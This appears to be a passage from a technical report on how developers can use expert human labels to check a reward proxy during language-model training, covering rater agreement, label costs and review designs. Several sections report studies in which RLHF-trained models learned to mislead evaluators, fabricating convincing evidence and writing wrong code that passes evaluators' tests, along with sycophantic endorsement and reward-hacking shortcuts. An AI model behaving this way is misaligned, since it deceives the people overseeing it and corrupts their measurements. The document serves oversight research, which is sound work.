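Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters agree 73% of the time on an evenly split choice, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 50% and κ is 0.46. In this balanced case, random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/κ.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with numerical ratings:

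α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores.

Both statistics are more informative than raw agreement when faults are rare. Suppose two experts each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs but have only five flags in common. They agree on 97% of outputs, yet kappa is only 0.23.

However, kappa also depends on how common the fault is. For experts who are 84% accurate, kappa is 0.46 when half of the outputs are bad and 0.14 when 5% are. A fall in kappa during training may therefore mean only that the policy has improved. Neither statistic can distinguish random lapses from differences in the raters' standards, or detect a mistake that all the raters make.

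High agreement can also come from the form of the questions. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three language models grade writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings, with no shared criteria under them, restored 62% of the total agreement.

### How much experts agree

In recent studies, agreement between experts ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance. In *EmbodiSafety*, two experts checked narrow points, such as whether an answer identified the source of a risk, and their kappas ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Agreement was lower in three studies of broader questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covered ratings of empathy, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues,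 2026) covered a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) covered AI safety researchers' judgments of research proposals written by a language model.

| Judgment | Experts and sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 186 physicians, 29,511 cases, usually two physicians per case | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases |
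| How empathic a reply is | 3 experts, 200 conversations | Alpha 0.29 to 0.78 on 21 questions, median 0.55 |
| Whether a reply soothes, offers a new perspective or endorses the user's view | 2 clinically trained raters, 60 replies | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Which safety research proposal is better | 10 researchers, 135 proposals, four researchers per proposal | 53% before discussion |

The physicians' kappa is only about 0.4, despite their modest rate of disagreement, because they passed 77% of the answers and so would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of this disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of a split were 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.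 Supplying the missing context should help, but only a little, because these problems with the questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more about visible behavior than about inferred states. Median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Asking experts about something they can point to in the text should therefore lower the noise floor, as long as the answer still reflects what the developers care about.

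Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Overall, discussion did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence, based on 65 comparisons. The final benchmark also required a clear difference in scores, and agreement on its 92 pairs was about 77%.

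That filter suits a benchmark, but it would bias a spot check, because the proxy may fail on the outputs that experts are unsure about. Developers can record the experts' confidence and still count every output.

An automated analysis of the recorded discussions attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. Discussion can correct these errors. Another 44% came from researchers disagreeing about what would work or what matters, and averaging out those differences would take more researchers.

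### False flags and rare failures

Even careful experts can greatly overestimate the rate of a rare failure. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are real failures, a rate of 0.1%. The experts flag nine of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the good outputs, adding about 100 false flags. About 92% of the flags are then wrong, and the flag rate is about 11 times the true failure rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier also works for human labels. If experts flag a share t of real failures and wrongly flag a share f of good outputs, the failure rate is (flag rate − f) / (t − f). With a flag rate of 1.09%, t = 90% and f = 1%, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. The correction makes the estimate much less precise, however. Let F be the flag rate and r the corrected failure rate. If the experts label n outputs, and developers measure f on n₀ good outputs and t on n₁ failures, then:

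variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² × t(1 − t)/n₁] / (t − f)²

Even if the developers know f and t exactly, they need about 14 times as many labels as they would with perfect experts. They also need a very accurate value of f. If they assume f is 1% when it is really 1.1%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 40,000 good outputs.

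Rechecking only the flagged outputs takes far fewer labels, adding just 1% to the total. If a second expert with the same error rates examines the 109 flagged outputs, about eight real failures and one false flag remain. This works only if the two experts err independently. If a good output looks like a failure to everyone, the second expert will confirm the mistake.

### Three raters on one output, or one rater on three

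When comparing two checkpoints, it is usually better to label new outputs than to relabel the same ones. For example, experts who are each 84% accurate might provide 600 labels per checkpoint. If three experts label each of 200 outputs, their majority verdicts are 93% accurate and the smallest detectable change is about 16 points. If one expert labels each of 600 outputs, the smallest detectable change is about 12 points.

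*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this result for deciding which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Taking the majority of three labels per output multiplies the factor 2q − 1 by at most 1.5, whereas labeling three times as many outputs divides the sampling error by √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers large labeling budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exceptions at smaller ones.

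Dorner and Hardt list situations where their advice may not hold, and two of them matter for spot checks. First, developers may need to know the exact level of quality, which random errors distort. Second, label errors may favor the worse system, as they would if a policy had learned to write bad answers that look good. A majority vote helps with such answers only if most experts see through them. If each expert has a 60% chance of being fooled, there is a 65% chance that a majority of three will be fooled.

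*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends more raters per item. The paper simulates comparisons between models using existing sets of human ratings, in which each rater had judged many items. Ignoring this overlap made the results look too certain. With 5,000 safety ratings of conversations, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 without accounting for who gave each rating, and 0.045 after accounting for it. With ratings of toxic comments, allowing for shared raters increased the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

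The two recommendations differ partly because their goals differ. Dorner and Hardt treat the majority view as the truth, whereas Pandita and colleagues use some measures of how well a model matches the full range of human opinion. On the safety ratings, those measures worked best with 40 to 100 raters per conversation. One rater per toxic comment was enough when the measure was accuracy against the most common label.

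A spot check of average quality can therefore use one label for most outputs, spread over as many experts as possible. Some outputs still need two labels so that developers can estimate agreement. With 100 double-labeled outputs and 73% agreement, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 64% to 82%. An observed fall of 6.8 points could then correspond to a true fall of 8.5 to 12.7 points, before allowing for sampling error in the fall itself.

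### When experts make the proxy's mistakes

Gold labels can also be wrong in the proxy's favor. A reward model learns from human choices, so training against it can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Both the proxy and gold scores will then rise.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), demonstrated this with two early models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often:

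| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments made without time limits | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

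After training, the question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

A spot check could miss this completely. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct at both checkpoints, and experts approve 90% of the correct ones. If they approve 41% of the wrong answers at the first checkpoint and 65% at the second, their overall approval rises from 65.5% to 77.5%. If the proxy score also rises by 12 points, the proxy–gold gap does not change, and more labels only make the false improvement look more certain. Correcting the second result with the first checkpoint's error rates would increase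 the error, because it would estimate that 74% of the answers are correct. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be misled in the same way.

The experiment used small models, short time limits and non-specialist evaluators. It shows that training can increase shared error, but not how large the increase would be with current models and better-qualified experts.

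Chi and colleagues found that raters missed a similar difference in a newer model, GPT-5.6, although the study changed the model's instructions instead of training it. The model endorsed distressed users' interpretations of events more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist. The 94 members of the public who rated the replies found both versions about equally helpful. Even when public raters were asked directly about endorsement, a majority vote of about three of them caught only 18 of 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had identified. Comparing helpfulness ratings would therefore not have revealed the difference, and adding more raters of the same kind might not have either.

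Better-qualified experts are one remedy, but they can also share a gap in knowledge. The three language models in Song and colleagues' study all gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a for-profit tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. When the models had to recall relevant background knowledge before grading, two of the scores fell to 6.5 and 3.7, while the third stayed at 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the scores now reflected the ban. Human experts could also write down the relevant facts and rules before they read an answer.

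More time may also help. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers can find them, but Wen and colleagues did not test how the error rate changes with the time allowed. Language models could also help experts by criticizing an answer, writing test cases, breaking the task into smaller parts or debating each other, though Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors.

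When developers have an answer key, a hidden test suite or a recorded outcome for a task, they can measure directly how often the policy's wrong answers fool the experts. They withhold this information from the experts, mix wrong answers written by the current policy into the ordinary batch and count how many the experts approve. With 100 wrong answers from each checkpoint, a rise in approval from 41% to 65% would be about 3.5 standard errors. The wrong answers have to be new each time, because those from an earlier checkpoint would not show whether the policy has become more persuasive. The results may not carry over to tasks that nobody can check, where experts may be easier or harder to fool.

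## What expert evaluation costs and how fast it can be done

An expert can judge a short answer in a few minutes, but a professional document can take two hours, and a long agent run may take a whole day. The time per label determines whether developers can afford hundreds of labels per checkpoint or only a handful. It also affects how far training has progressed by the time the labels arrive.

### The parts of the cost

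To judge an output, an expert has to understand the task, read or replay the output, check it and write a verdict. Developers also have to recruit and train each expert. If that takes H hours and the expert then produces n labels, the full time per label is:

time per label = understanding + reading + checking + verdict + H/n

An expert judging a short answer may spend most of the time checking it, for example by looking up a cited source. For a long report, the expert also has to read reference files and repeat calculations. For an agent trajectory, the expert also has to read the commands the agent ran and the results it saw, because a correct final file doesn't show whether the agent copied it. Writing the verdict takes a few minutes whatever the length of the output, since it needs only a few sentences of reasons. Vetting and training experts takes more time per label when outputs are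 long, because each expert produces fewer labels. Four hours of vetting and training add about 1 minute per label if the expert judges 200 short answers, but 24 minutes per label if the expert judges ten long reports.

### Measured times and prices

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how long experts take to grade professional work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, with outputs such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For the public set of 220 tasks, experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, which is worth $361 at median US wages. A table in the same paper gives a higher average of 9.5 hours. Task writers had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

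Other experts from the same occupations graded the results. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in detail. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which comes to $86 at median wages. The market price is probably higher, because the experts had more experience than the median worker.

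Grading therefore took about a quarter as long as doing the task. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes per task, so an expert needed about 24 times as long to review its work as the model needed to produce it. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time to review GPT-5's work and redo it where necessary, using the model reduced the total time by only about 11%.

For their main results, they collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour per comparison, that is almost 2,000 hours of expert time for one model. These are the times from GDPval and from two studies described earlier:

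| What people judged | Time per label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping search results (Divekar) | about 1 minute | 100 labels in two hours |
| An answer about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | up to 3 minutes | time limit |
| A short program (Wen and colleagues) | up to 10 minutes | time limit |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 109 minutes | average for first-time grading |

Even with longer reviews, two GDPval experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. If we ignore ties and assume that wins and losses are equally common, measuring a change at this level of agreement takes about 2.4 times as many labels as it would with perfect experts. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. A policy that improves during training may therefore need more labels at later checkpoints, and each label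 may still take two hours.

An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for human experts, and they still recommend using them.

Developers can reduce the cost by having one expert judge several outputs for the same prompt, because the expert then has to understand the task only once. Suppose that understanding a task takes F minutes, that judging each output takes another V minutes, and that the gaps on outputs for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. For a fixed number of hours, the estimate of the mean gap is most precise when the number of outputs per prompt is:

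m = √( (F/V) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If F is 80 minutes, V is 30 minutes and ρ is 0.3, m is about 2.5. Judging two or three outputs per prompt then takes about 17% less time than judging one, for the same precision. Comparisons between checkpoints benefit more. An expert can judge an old and a new output in 140 minutes if both are for the same prompt, compared with 220 minutes if they are for different prompts. Using the same prompt also reduces the sampling error.

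### Tasks that take people more than a day

As models improve, evaluators have to give them longer tasks, which take more time to check. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. The new report added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks.

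If grading took the same fraction of working time as in GDPval, an expert would need almost nine hours to grade a task that takes a person 32 hours. This is only an extrapolation. A failed test can show within seconds that a result is bad, while checking for reward hacking may require the expert to follow everything the agent did.

Tasks without checkable answers are also harder for automatic graders. Newsroom America reports that METR staff scored model-designed evaluations and considered none of them useful. Even so, METR described newer models as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Automatic scores can mislead even when a program can run the check, as METR found with code that passed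 its tests but was not ready to use.

Human solutions to compare against can cost even more than the grading. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the rising cost of evaluation, considers 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour. GDPval's median wages come to about $47 an hour, so estimates for the same review can differ sixfold depending on the hourly rate. A spot check that measures win rates against human work also needs such solutions, though developers can reuse them at every checkpoint. Comparing against the starting policy's answers instead avoids this expense.

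### Waiting for the labels

Evaluations by outside organizations give a rough idea of the delay. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the model's capabilities, and used five tasks. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks public models, METR warns that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. These evaluations involve far more than labeling a sample of outputs, but each covers only one version of a model.

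For a panel of experts, the minimum delay depends on the amount of work and the number of people:

working days = (labels × hours per label) / (experts × hours per day)

Suppose ten experts each spend six hours a day judging outputs, and developers want 200 labels. The panel would finish in about half a working day if each label took 10 minutes, but would need almost seven working days if each took two hours. A larger panel would be faster, but developers would have to recruit and train more people.

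If a training step takes ten minutes, the run advances 144 steps a day, and labels that take seven working days, or about nine calendar days, arrive roughly 1,300 steps later. In one of the CHERRL runs described earlier, a shortcut spread from a fifth to three fifths of high-scoring answers in 18 steps, which would take three hours at this pace. By the time the panel reports, the policy may behave very differently from the one the panel judged.

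Developers can pause training until the labels arrive, or continue and return to the checked checkpoint if the labels reveal a problem. If computing time is the only concern, continuing wastes less of it, because the waiting time is lost only when the developers have to roll back, rather than at every check. With 20 checks, a two-day wait for each and two rollbacks, pausing loses 40 days of training and continuing loses four. Developers who continue have to keep the earlier checkpoints, and they should not collect new training data from a policy that may have drifted.

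Pausing makes sense before a step that developers can't undo, such as releasing the model to users or letting an agent act on real systems. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but by then people had received the sycophantic answers and may have acted on them.

Developers can also combine a slow check with a fast one. While the panel works through a random sample, one or two experts could read 20 high-scoring short answers the same day. If the outputs are long, five experts could each read one. If they find a likely shortcut, the developers can pause the run before the panel finishes.

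### Reading only part of a trajectory

Studies have measured the errors in cheaper labels more often than the expert time those labels save. A simple calculation shows the likely trade-off when experts read only excerpts of trajectories. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to understand a task and five hours to read the whole trajectory. Reading a random tenth instead cuts the total to one hour, so the expert can cover 5.5 times as many trajectories in the same time. But a fault that appears in only one place has a 10% chance of being in the excerpt, so the expert finds about 55% as many such faults per hour as with full reading.

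Excerpts are much worse than whole trajectories for finding faults that the expert can see only by comparing two distant passages, such as a failed test and a later claim that it passed. If the expert reads a random tenth of the passages, the chance of seeing both is about 1%. Even with 5.5 times as many trajectories, the expert finds only about 5% as many of these faults per hour as when reading whole trajectories.

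Developers can improve on random excerpts by always including the request, the final result and any commands that an automatic rule flags. They can choose the remaining passages at random and use the known selection probabilities to estimate the fault rate, as in importance sampling. An expert who has read only part of the work still can't reliably judge its overall quality.

### Reviewing with a model's help

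A language model can help the expert by summarizing a trajectory, running extra tests or pointing out suspicious passages. But if it tends to miss the same errors as the reward model, it may draw the expert's attention away from the errors that the spot check should find. The GDPval grader provides only indirect evidence of this risk, because it replaced the expert instead of helping one. It agreed less with human experts on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models.

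To test an assistant, developers can randomly assign outputs to experts with and without its help, then compare the time taken and the failures found. Developers could also use assisted labels as a cheap score and correct them with full reviews of some of the same outputs. Let c be the cost of an assisted label as a share of the cost of a full one, and let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of label. With the best division of the budget, and assisted labels calibrated to the full ones, the cost relative to using only full reviews is:

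relative cost = (ρ√c + √(1 − ρ²))²

If an assisted label takes 30 minutes and a full one takes two hours, c, the ratio of the two times, is 0.25. Under the cost-optimal plan of Angelopoulos and colleagues, combining the two kinds of label then takes about 21% fewer hours than full reviews alone if their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.8 the combination saves nothing, and below that it takes more hours.

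A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement when wins and losses are equally common. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time after full reviews, so assisted labels would be unlikely to reach that threshold on similar work. Fully automatic scores can save expert time at much lower correlations because they cost almost nothing. Developers could also use assisted labels without correcting them, which would be far cheaper, but the measured gap would then include any bias from the assistant.

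### Having experts see only flagged outputs

In a staged review, a cheaper rater checks every output and an expert examines only the ones that rater flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain a serious fault. The cheaper rater spends five minutes on each output, catches 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. The 60% catch rate matches the public raters' result in the earlier study of distressed users.

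The expert then reviews 61 outputs, of which 12 have real faults. At two hours each, the reviews take 122 hours instead of 2,000, plus 83 hours from the cheaper rater, but this process misses eight faults.

The missed faults become a bigger problem when the policy changes. If training makes the fault harder to spot, so that the cheaper rater catches only 30% of cases instead of 60%, the confirmed rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6% while the true rate stays at 2%, and the developers see an improvement that hasn't happened. Experts could check for this by labeling random unflagged outputs, but detecting the rise in missed faults would take about 4,600 labels from each checkpoint. Mixing known failures into the cheaper rater's batch costs much less. About 40 at each checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting that drop in the catch rate, but only if the planted failures resemble the ones the current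 policy produces.

Experts can also correct false alarms. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work. About 29% of the ratings called the output bad or catastrophic (roughly 3% catastrophic), while 23% judged it better than the professional's. The experts did not rate outputs that had won, so their ratings can't be used to estimate how many failures the original graders missed.

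### A budget of 200 expert hours

Suppose developers have 200 expert hours for a run with 20 checkpoints, or ten hours per checkpoint. The 200 hours cost about $9,500 at GDPval's median wages and $60,000 at $300 an hour. The table compares two kinds of output. The detectable changes are calculated assuming, as before, correct labels, fresh prompts, a standard deviation of 50 points and an 80% chance of detection.

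| | 10 minutes per label | 2 hours per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per checkpoint | 60 | 5 |
| Labels in the whole run | 1,200 | 100 |
| Smallest detectable drift between two neighboring checkpoints | 26 points | about 89 points |
| Smallest detectable change between the first ten checkpoints and the last ten | 8 points | 28 points |
| Failure rate with a 95% chance of appearing at a given checkpoint | 4.9% | 45% |
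| Failure rate with a 95% chance of appearing during the run | 0.25% | 3.0% |

The 89-point figure is rough because the formula is unreliable for such small samples, but an exact test gives a similar result. A drop from five wins out of five at one checkpoint to two out of five at the next would not be statistically significant. If the experts disagreed as often as they did in GDPval, the smallest detectable changes would all be about one and a half times as large. Even with ten-minute labels, the smallest detectable drift between neighboring checkpoints would then be about 40 points.

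Pooling labels across checkpoints helps, but it delays detection. A sequential test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 37 labels on average to detect a gap 20 points above the acceptable limit. Experts can produce that many within one checkpoint if each label takes ten minutes, but need about eight checkpoints if each takes two hours. The failure rates for the whole run also assume the rate stays constant. A fault that occurs only at the last checkpoint, in 3% of outputs, has a 14% chance of appearing among that checkpoint's five labels.

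When each label takes two hours, looking for shortcuts among high-scoring outputs makes more sense than measuring the average gap at every checkpoint. A random sample of five such outputs has a 91% chance of including at least two examples of a shortcut that appears in 60% of them, but only a 26% chance if the shortcut appears in 20%. Of 200 hours of expert time, developers could spend 100 on these checks, using five hours per checkpoint to label two or three outputs. In the other 100 hours, experts could label 25 random outputs at an early checkpoint and 25 at the end, enough to detect a change of about 40 points.

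Automatic scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed. In their study of translation metrics, Gao and colleagues use only outputs that already have human scores to calculate the share of labels saved, so developers could estimate it after the first few checks. If the saving were 40%, 200 hours of expert labeling with the scores would be as informative as about 333 hours without them.

Training the experts also uses part of the budget. If ten experts need four hours each, 160 hours remain for labeling, enough for 48 short labels or four long ones per checkpoint. Training only two experts would take eight hours, but the results would then depend heavily on how strict those two are.
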